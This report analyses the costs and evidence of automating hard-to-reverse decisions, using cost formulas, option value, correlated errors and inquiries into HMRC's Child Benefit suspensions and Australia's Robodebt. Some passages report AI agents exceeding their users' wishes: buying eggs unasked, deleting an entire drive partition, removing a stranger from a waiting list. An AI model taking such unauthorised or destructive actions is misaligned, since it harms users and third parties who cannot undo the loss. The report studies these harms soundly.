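# Automating high-stakes, hard-to-reverse decisions: the evidence on harm and liability

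## Automated decisions, stops and what can be undone

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or carry out decisions about people, money or property. Hospitals use it to suggest drugs and doses, insurers to approve or refuse claims, banks to release or hold payments, and governments to set benefits and collect debts. Some of this software uses machine learning, which derives its rule statistically from past cases. Much of it instead uses rules that people wrote in advance, or data matching, which compares two sets of records and flags the differences. Many of the best-documented failures involve only rules or data matching, so describing them as AI errors is often inaccurate.

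Most software mistakes do little harm. If a program summarises a document badly, the user repeats the task and loses a minute. This is a re-run, meaning that the only loss is the effort of repeating the task. A wrong decision that has already taken effect needs repair, which means that somebody has to undo it or compensate for it, by appeal, refund, restoration or damages. The operator is the organisation or person that puts a system to work and decides which checks it has. Checks are slow and cost money, so operators always have a reason to remove them, and the person who needs the repair is often somebody else.

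### Four decisions and what follows them

Suppose a hospital program recommends a drug. The doctor sees the suggestion while writing the order and accepts it, changes it or ignores it. A pharmacist or nurse may also check the order before the patient gets the drug. The patient bears the consequences and may never learn that software was involved. Until the drug is given, staff can undo the decision by cancelling the order. Afterwards, doctors can only treat the drug's effects.

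American health insurers often deny claims before treatment. They require prior authorisation for some care, which means they will not pay unless they approve it beforehand. This is routine in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) count 35 million members, 55% of those eligible, in *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, a brief for the health-policy organisation KFF. In a companion brief with the same main title, Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of members are in plans that require prior authorisation for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital and nursing-facility stays. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member per month, so they save money when they refuse care and have an incentive to deny it with or without software.

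After a refusal, the patient or the doctor can appeal to the plan, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Members of the other insurance programmes that KFF examined get no such automatic review. In the meantime, the patient waits, pays privately or goes without. A letter can reverse the denial, but it cannot undo any weeks the patient spent without treatment.

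Once a payment has left, the sender no longer controls the money. The recipient may return it, a bank or card company may reverse the payment, or a court may order the money's return. If the recipient has spent it or vanished, the sender has only a legal claim. Wrongly withholding money also does harm. In its draft guidance on automated decisions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an automated fraud check that freezes a bank account. While the account is frozen, the customer cannot use the money to pay the rent.

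AI agents have also begun to make payments. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending money or deleting files, towards a goal a user has set, whereas a plain chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card. The error was a nuisance at that price, but the same thing could have happened with a more expensive purchase.

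The fourth decision is to end a contract, as when a platform closes a seller's account, an insurer cancels a policy or a landlord's software terminates a lease. The other party loses the income, the cover or the home from that day. Once a new tenant has signed or the work has gone to another supplier, an operator who admits the mistake may be able to offer only damages. Wang and colleagues' collection includes a small case with the same structure. An agent trying out a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place when its user asked it to. The stranger had no dealings with the agent or its user.

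### How much the software decides

People can have more or less control over each of these decisions. In the contract example, software may recommend that a firm end the contract, and nothing happens until a manager acts. It may decide unless a person objects, so that termination notices go out on Friday except for the names a manager has struck off. Or it may decide and act, and the manager reads about it afterwards, if at all. A firm can describe the Friday arrangement as human oversight, but if the manager is ill or busy, the contract ends, whereas it would continue if the software only made a recommendation.

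A recommendation can also become a decision without any change to the software. SCHUFA, a German company, uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to repay a loan, and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

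The Court's reasoning depended on who could explain the refusal. If only the bank's final act counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how the score was calculated. The Court did not set a figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the rule applies, which leaves a wide range of cases unresolved.

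The ICO's draft turns this idea into a test that operators can apply. Human involvement is "meaningful" only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, has the authority to change it, understands the system's limits and takes the relevant data into account. Spot checks fail the test because no one reviews the decisions that aren't sampled. An employer passes if its clocking-in system flags a late worker and a manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, but a factory whose software sets each shift's pay from predicted productivity fails.

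The ICO's legal concept of a decision is narrower than the ordinary one in one respect. In the ICO's view, a program that only applies a simple rule fixed in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own, because a human made the decision when writing the rule. That view may be sound as law, but it is little help in thinking about harm, since a faulty rule can harm as many people as a faulty model.

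Even a reviewer with time, training and authority may still fail to review a decision properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, and many experiments have tried to measure it.

### Stops, hard blocks and soft warnings

A stop is a point where an automated process must halt until a person or an independent check allows it to continue. For example, a bank may hold every transfer above a certain sum until a second employee releases it. A hard block is a stop that the person or program being checked cannot override, as when a drug-ordering system rejects a dangerous dose and the doctor who entered it cannot force it through. A soft warning is an alert that the user can dismiss and then proceed, such as a pop-up about a possible allergy.

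Hospital software uses both "soft-stops" and "hard-stops". According to the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft-stop usually requires only that the user acknowledge it, while a hard-stop prevents the order or allows it only after a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist. Doctors dismiss many soft-stops. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can rise above 90%, though that is the top of the range. Many of these dismissals are correct because the alert was false, but clinicians who dismiss false alarms all day come to dismiss true ones by habit. They can't dismiss a hard-stop by habit, but a mistaken hard-stop delays treatment that the patient needs.

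People can easily mistake an instruction to an AI agent for a block. Wang and colleagues point out that "do not delete anything" is a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete would be a hard block.

Lawyers and engineers also use "stop" for halting a system that is already running, as the red button on an escalator does. An emergency button protects people only if someone notices the danger and acts, whereas a stop like the bank's keeps the money where it is if nobody does anything. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps while riders passed for more than twenty minutes. The button was marked and anyone could press it, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later.

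Emergency halts also seem to be uncommon where AI has done harm. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 published incidents and found no halt in roughly 80% of them. Where a halt had been possible, what was missing was usually the legal or institutional authority to order one in cases of economic and informational harm, and the technical means in cases of physical harm or harm involving agents.

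### Three senses of "hard to reverse"

Some effects are physically impossible to undo, such as when a patient has swallowed a drug or the only copy of a file is gone. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that, while clearing a single project's cache, deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed. More generally, they argue that an operation can be undone only if it was designed to keep what a reversal needs. Before the system runs, the operator therefore largely determines what can be undone, by choosing which operations to permit and whether to keep backups out of their reach.

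Other decisions can be reversed, but only slowly or with difficulty. A misdirected payment may come back after months of letters, and a wrongly dismissed worker may win at a tribunal a year later. The repair rate is the share of wrong decisions that someone corrects before they do lasting harm, so a refund that reaches a family after its eviction does not count towards it.

A third group of decisions can be reversed only if the victim knows and complains. The repair may be quick and free and still not happen. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, that 11.5% of the denials were appealed, and that 80.7% of the appeals overturned the denial. Of every 1,000 denials, about 93 were overturned on appeal and about 885 were never appealed.

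The overturn rate, here about four in five, is the share of appealed denials that are reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right documents. The number of mistakes among the 885 is unknown, so the repair rate is too.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* makes a related distinction between human involvement, which happens while someone is still making the decision, and human intervention, which happens after the software has made it and only for a person who asks. Involvement can stop an error before the decision is made, while intervention offers a way to correct it afterwards. An operator who offers an appeal instead of a prior check therefore relies on the people harmed by errors to find them.

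A decision can also become harder to undo over time. In the first week, a complaint is enough to correct a wrongful denial. If the illness advances while the appeal is pending, part of the damage becomes permanent, even if the reviewer overturns the denial.

These problems get worse at scale. A tired clerk gets some files wrong in different ways, but a common-cause error is a single fault that makes many decisions wrong in the same way at once. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the coding agent of a company called Lovable wrote an inverted access check, which let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw. Appeals offices and refund desks can handle a small, steady number of unrelated mistakes, but a common-cause error may send them thousands in a week.

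### The evidence and its weak points

Evidence on the effects of automating such decisions comes from very different kinds of sources. Theory can show when a check is worthwhile, but the answer is only as reliable as the error rates and costs used to calculate it. Official inquiries can often compel documents and witnesses, and they give the fullest accounts of causes. But they are held only after disasters, and they seldom compare the automated system with the clerks it replaced. Regulators' findings are narrower because they concern breaches of particular rules, and many come from settlements, so nobody has contested the facts at a hearing.

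Lawsuits are often weak evidence of harm, because a complaint is an allegation until a court rules on it, and many cases end before that. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Apple paid $95 million to settle claims that Siri had captured private conversations, without admitting liability. A settlement like that shows how much the company was willing to pay to end the case, but very little about what the software did.

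Field studies observe real hospitals, often before and after a change, but other changes in the same months can affect the results, and prescriptions are easier to count than injured patients. Experiments can isolate how a machine's advice affects the person reading it, but participants usually know that no patient or claimant will suffer if they respond too quickly.

Insurance statistics cover millions of cases but give little detail about them. KFF complains that insurers must publish percentages but not the underlying counts or a breakdown by type of service. The required figures do not show whether a person or a program made each refusal, so they cannot by themselves separate the effect of automation from the effect of a strict policy.

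Incident records, the main source of evidence on AI agents, contain what somebody chose to disclose. Among the records of acting agents in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 44 of the 56 cases from real-world use had a real consequence, compared with 2 of the 164 that came from responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately before making it public. The proportion of harmful cases in such a collection depends heavily on how the cases entered it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues decline to infer from their own 695 incidents how often agents fail.

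## Why an error can cost more than running the task again

Whether a stop is worth having depends on what happens after an error as well as on how often errors occur.

### What a stop is worth

Suppose a system decides wrongly in a share p of cases. Someone corrects a share r of those errors before they do lasting harm (r is the repair rate), and each repair costs R. The other errors, a share 1 − r, each cause a lasting loss L. The average error therefore costs rR + (1 − r)L. Multiplying by p gives the average cost per case, counting the cases that went right. A stop that catches a share d of the errors saves that share of the cost. If the stop costs c per case, it pays when

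d × p × [rR + (1 − r)L] > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a system is wrong in 5% of cases. One error in ten is repaired for $100, and each of the others causes a $10,000 loss. The average error costs $10 + $9,000 = $9,010, or $450.50 when spread across all cases. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves $225.25 per case, so it is worth paying up to about $225 per case to review them all, even though 95% are correct. For most real systems, the repair rate is unknown.

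The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | p | r | R | L | d | Most a review is worth, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 10% | $100 | $10,000 | 50% | $225.25 |
| A task that can simply be re-run | 5% | 100% | $1 | none | 50% | $0.025 |
| A reviewer who approves nearly everything | 5% | 10% | $100 | $10,000 | 2% | $9.01 |
| A good appeals system | 5% | 90% | $100 | $10,000 | 50% | $27.25 |
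| More accurate software | 0.5% | 10% | $100 | $10,000 | 50% | $22.53 |

When running a task again fully fixes an error, a review is worth two and a half cents, so it makes sense to let the software run and redo whatever it gets wrong. An operator who learned to do this on drafting and search tasks would make a serious mistake by doing the same with claims or payments, where a review is worth about 9,000 times as much at the same error rate.

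The reviewer's alertness matters almost as much. At $20 a case, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves eleven times what the review costs, while one who catches 2% costs more than they save, though both may hold the same position. More accurate software lowers the value of a review, but if it made a tenth as many errors, a $20 review that caught half of them would still just pay for itself.

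The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer blocks a correct decision. These matter because correct decisions are far more common than wrong ones. If a reviewer blocks a share f of the correct decisions, at a cost of F each, the stop costs a further (1 − p) × f × F per case. With F at $1,000, blocking 5% of correct decisions costs $47.50 per case, and blocking about 24% uses up the whole $225. With the more accurate software, blocking just over 2% uses up the whole benefit. An operator can therefore tolerate fewer false alarms from reviewers as the system improves.

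The formula also leaves out delay, which can matter more than everything it includes. It relies on averages too, but a reviewer may catch half the errors and still miss the expensive ones if those are harder to see. Not everyone accepts that a dollar figure can represent a death or an eviction, though an operator who refuses to choose a figure still has to decide how much to spend on checking.

### The value of waiting

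In the cases so far, the reviewer already had all the information needed. Sometimes the information arrives later, and a stop is useful because it keeps the choice open until then. Economists first worked this out for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) report similar results. Henry's example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris.

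*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates in its simplest form the model Fisher developed with Arrow. A planner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods, and learns at the start of the second how much the preserved land is worth. Development is permanent, so only preserving the land in the first period leaves a choice for the second. The usual shortcut is to replace the uncertain future benefit with its average and choose immediately. Fisher calls this irrational and admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author", have done it. Henry showed that the shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

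The same reasoning applies to closing a seller's account. Suppose a platform's software flags a seller as a possible fraud, and closing the account would permanently destroy the business. If the seller is honest (a 60% chance), keeping the account open is worth $300 to everyone concerned. If the seller is a fraud (a 40% chance), keeping it open loses $700. On average, keeping the account open loses $100 (0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $700). Closing it gives zero, so a program that compares averages closes it.

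Now suppose that waiting a week will bring documents that show whether the seller is honest. If so, the platform keeps the account and gains $300, and if not, it closes the account and gets zero. The average is 0.6 × $300 = $180, compared with zero for closing at once. This $180 difference is the option value, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning minus the best expected gain from choosing before. It can't be negative, since someone who learns more can always make the same choice they would have made without the information.

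Waiting also costs money. If a fraudulent seller would steal $125 during the week, the average cost of waiting is 0.4 × $125 = $50, and waiting is still better by $130. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investors, which is to make an irreversible commitment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information still to come. By this rule, the platform should wait unless the week costs more than $180.

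The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* explains that the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. Operators are most likely to neglect the learning. If the account sits in a queue for a week while nobody asks for documents, the platform learns nothing and the $50 is wasted. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that some delays miss an opportunity that won't return.

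The theory gives the direction of the correction but little indication of its size. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, the value of waiting was real but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. There is also a technical dispute about how far the result extends beyond simple choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Closing an account or denying a claim is close to the simple yes-or-no choice in the original model, so the result is more likely to hold in those cases.

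### One fault in many decisions

The cost formula depends on the average error rate, which can be the same whether errors occur one at a time or all together. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong on average, or 500 a day. If the errors are independent, the daily total is almost always between about 435 and 565. If they all come from one fault that occurs one day in twenty, there are no errors on nineteen days and 10,000 on the twentieth.

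An appeals office that can handle 600 cases a day can easily keep up with independent errors, if the people affected complain. When errors are correlated, the office falls 9,400 cases behind on the twentieth day. Many of the people in that backlog will wait until a correction can no longer help them, so the repair rate drops when the number of errors is highest. An operator who multiplies the average number of errors by the usual repair rate will therefore underestimate the loss.

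A common-cause error is easier to find, however. Checking 50 random decisions a day catches only two or three of the 500 independent errors, but when every decision is wrong, the first case checked reveals the fault, provided that the checker doesn't make the same mistake. Staff can therefore guard against a day when every decision is wrong with little work, by checking a small sample before the decisions take effect.

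Nuclear engineers have long treated such faults as a separate problem, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls common cause failure. Shared faults matter most where an operator relies on a second check. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors will get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses are errors the other would miss for the same reason, just over 5% will get past both. The second reviewer then catches about half of the errors the first missed, instead of nine-tenths.

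Programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version was run on a million test cases. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once, because the students found the same parts of the problem hard. Redundancy can still be worth the money. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using multiple versions usefully improved reliability even without independence.

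When operators use one AI model to check another, both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct wherever it would have made the same mistake.

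Copies of the same model are even weaker checks on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together did no better than one agent alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from different companies and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These are older models, and some of the questions may have leaked into their training data.

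*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on what the analyst counts as independent. If one wrong answer is a popular misconception, even models with nothing in common will tend to choose it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models agree too much, but it makes little difference to an operator choosing a second check, because an error that both models miss gets through regardless of why they missed it.

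Errors can also be harder to correct when operators all make the same ones. Someone refused a loan by mistake can normally try another lender, but not if every lender uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this worry is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and sharing one only changes which ten. They accept that sharing matters more when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, though they doubt that hiring works that way. Their argument is less reassuring about loans and medical insurance claims, which seem closer to the fixed-score case because approving one applicant does not take a place from another.

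### Speed and the chance to intervene

A person can stop a faulty process only if it runs long enough for someone to notice the problem. If a faulty program sends 100 payments a second and staff need ten minutes to notice and shut it down, it will have sent 60,000 payments. A clerk who makes 100 payments a day would have made about two in that time. In 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

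The sociologist Charles Perrow called processes like this tightly coupled. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that major accidents become almost inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that failures interact in unexpected ways. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the marks of tight coupling: steps cannot wait or change order, the goal can be reached in only one way, and there is little slack in staff or supplies. A university, by contrast, can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision. The entry lists banks and hospitals among the systems at risk.

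Automation often tightly couples steps that used to be loosely coupled. When a letter took three days to pass between two offices, the delay happened to give someone time to call and say the figure was wrong. A direct link between the two offices' computers saves that time but also removes the chance to intervene.

Perrow was pessimistic about safety devices because each one adds complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that had been added to a reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell the case but think Perrow drew too pessimistic a conclusion from such cases. They say his argument holds against redundancy, but engineers have other methods, such as simpler designs and looser links between parts. Air traffic control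 is safe partly because the rules keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

A stop in a payment system serves the same purpose as that spacing. If the program must halt after every 1,000 payments until someone has checked a sample, a fault can affect at most 1,000 payments before anyone looks. But at 100 payments a second, a five-minute check after each batch cuts the rate of payment by about 97%. A cap on the size or number of payments slows the system much less, but it catches only faults that push payments over the limit.

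### When someone else bears the loss

The formula counts everyone's losses, but the operator decides whether to pay for a review and may bear few of those losses. Suppose the operator pays for repairs but bears none of the lasting loss. In the first example, the average error then costs the operator $10 instead of $9,010, and a review worth $225 to everyone together is worth only 25 cents to the operator. If courts or customers make the operator bear a tenth of the lasting loss, the review is worth $22.75 to the operator, who would still turn it down at a price of $50 even though it would prevent $225 of harm.

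Making repairs more expensive doesn't help much when repairs are rare. It can even make things worse, because an operator who pays only for successful complaints saves money by making it hard to complain.

Some operators gain from errors. Suppose an insurer keeps $2,000 each time a wrongful denial stands. With the same error and repair rates, it would lose about $45 per case by catching half the errors, even if the review were free. Automation makes it cheaper for the insurer to act on this incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

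Economists find the same pattern in land and resources. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private investors invest more than is best for society when their projects are irreversible and damage the environment. Perrow gives an example closer to removing a check. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more from moving premiums between currencies than from careful underwriting, so it hired traders and cut its property inspectors. More of the insured properties burned or exploded. The trading profits more than covered the company's losses, but the public bore the cost of the extra fires.

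### When the delay does the damage

The case for stops assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the wait. In medicine that is often false. Prior authorisation, for example, puts a stop between the doctor's decision and the treatment, and an illness can advance while the request sits in a queue. The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on emission cuts but also cannot reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better science. When both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, the option-value argument no longer favours waiting by default.

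Pausing cases for review can easily do more harm than it prevents. In the first example, the review saved $225 per case. If the delay causes a lasting loss of $10,000 in more than about 2.25% of cases, the losses exceed the savings, even before counting the reviewer's pay. For the reviewer who catches only 2% of errors, the threshold is less than one case in a thousand. A slow queue that ends in near-automatic approval is therefore likely to be worse than no review.

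Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens during the stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. This works because a stationary train is usually safe, unlike a patient waiting for treatment or a tenant waiting for a benefit payment.

Operators can often keep most of the benefit of review by exempting urgent cases. Suppose 5% of cases are urgent and a hold causes a $10,000 loss in 40% of those. The delay then costs an average of $200 per case, nearly all of the $225 that review saves. Exempting urgent cases avoids the whole $200 and, if errors are as common among them as among the rest, gives up about $11 of the saving. But someone has to identify the urgent cases quickly and correctly. If a program misclassifies them, some of the patients who most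 need a fast decision will be left waiting for review.

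## Official inquiries into automated benefit and debt decisions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. It had tried the method on a smaller group the year before, with an extra check that it then removed. HMRC has counts from before and after the removal, so its case comes unusually close to a test of the check's effect.

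### HMRC's child benefit checks

After a first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC tried to find such parents by data matching. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with passenger data from airlines and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

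The passenger data show who intended to fly. A parent who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have emigrated, and so could one who flew out and came home by ferry. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

Between March and December 2024, HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. When records suggested that a claimant had left the UK, experienced staff first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records wages and tax from employers. If the claimant seemed to have a UK job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC continued the payments, which screened out 12% of the matches. HMRC immediately suspended payments to 3,656 of the remaining claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about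 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. The other 39%, or 1,411 people, had been entitled to the payments. A cross-government board recommended a wider rollout.

HMRC had planned to use staff who knew compliance work for the rollout. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided that the PAYE check, which takes some judgement, was too complicated for them to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, working-level staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the claimant had lost the payments. An internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk and that no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise.

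The letter to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area grew from six pages in the pilot to 14 pages in the rollout, with more than 70 questions. The Home Office search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

Claimants had a month to reply to the letter. When HMRC scaled up in mid-September 2025, it had opened only about 2,000 enquiries, and about half of those were less than a month old. It then opened nearly 14,000 in the three weeks from 6 October. Calls from claimants rose sharply during those weeks, and at the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It also brought back a simplified PAYE check for people whose payments it had already suspended.

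| | 2024 pilot | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants the PAYE check cleared | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Claimants whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Of these, eligible or cleared by the later check | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Of these, ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Of these, undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

An earlier press report, The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, reported more than 17,000 wrongful suspensions. The watchdog's count of 14,156 is later and more complete.

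HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. But the match still largely determined who lost money, because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before the claimant could explain. A false match that got past the remaining checks therefore normally led to a suspension.

### How much the missing check explains

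The share of suspended claimants who proved eligible rose by 20.9 percentage points, from 38.6% in the pilot to 59.5% in the rollout. If the pilot had not included the check, HMRC would also have suspended the 527 people whom the check cleared, and the eligible share would have been 46.3%, or 7.7 points higher. If the rollout had included the check and HMRC had not suspended the 5,327 people it later cleared, 47.8% of the remaining 18,467 suspended claimants would have been eligible, 11.7 points below the actual figure. On these estimates, the lack of a check in the rollout accounts for between a little over a third and a little over half of the rise.

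Both estimates assume that everyone the check cleared was eligible. The simplified check was less thorough than the original and favoured the claimant, so the higher estimate may be too high. But the check covered only enquiries that were still open, so it missed anyone with a UK job who had already proved eligibility another way.

Something else must explain the rest. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some people counted as eligible were not, and the true error rate rose by less than the figures suggest. Because the five-year search could flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born, it may also have produced more false matches, but nobody has measured these effects separately.

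The count of ineligible people may also include mistakes. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who never saw the letter or gave up trying to answer it.

If HMRC had suspended 23,794 claimants at the pilot's error rate of 38.6%, it would still have cut off about 9,200 eligible people. Most of the harm therefore came from expanding a process that stopped payments before asking questions, and the missing check made that process worse.

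HMRC's redesign of March 2026 dealt with both problems. Staff now check PAYE records before contacting anyone, and claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to its search. HMRC also no longer checks people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, because they often fly out of Northern Ireland and return by land from Ireland. HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week and moved to 100 in late April, which leaves time to read the replies before the numbers grow.

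Asking claimants for information before stopping their payments costs little. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, or about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims it expects to find ineligible. At 2026 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an extra month of payments to an ineligible family costs about £195. HMRC can still try to recover that money, which is about 3% of the average saving.

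The £60 million compares with a first-year target of £128 million. HMRC projects £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, but it based those estimates on the pilot and has yet to update them. It has not calculated the cost of the repairs, and no estimate includes the losses of eligible claimants. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It backdated the payments but could not say how long people had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 23 pence for each eligible claimant it had suspended. In the cost formula, families bore nearly all of the lasting loss.

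HMRC points to the low number of complaints as a good sign, but people can be too busy getting their money back to complain. The Public Accounts Committee reports that the Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), has since written to the Treasury Committee's chair to welcome the watchdog's report.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

HMRC had a lawful power to suspend payments while it checked, but the Australian government raised debts without a proper legal basis. From July 2015 to November 2019 it ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. The scheme combined data matching with one fixed rule and used no machine learning. According to Justice Beach of the Federal Court in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the software took a person's income from tax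 records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits office each fortnight.

An example with invented benefit rates shows what goes wrong. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives $500 in each.

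Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each, including those in which she had no job. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be due only $50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

If she had earned a steady $1,000 all year and reported none of it in the second half, the same calculation would have been correct. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so averaging cannot distinguish honest reporting from under-reporting. An expert who reported to the later inquiry points out in an Austaxpolicy article that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

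A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Under Robodebt, the government could have asked employers for payslips when it found a discrepancy, but it required recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves. Those who didn't supply enough information were given a debt, and an unanswered letter or a lost payslip could be enough for this to happen. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

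Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. When officials later recalculated some of the debts properly, the true figure was at least as large as the amount they had collected. The debts were still unlawful because averaging alone could not establish them.

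### The warnings before and during Robodebt

In August 2022 the government set up a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Long extracts from its report appear in Beach's judgment. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised that the law based payments on people's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation.

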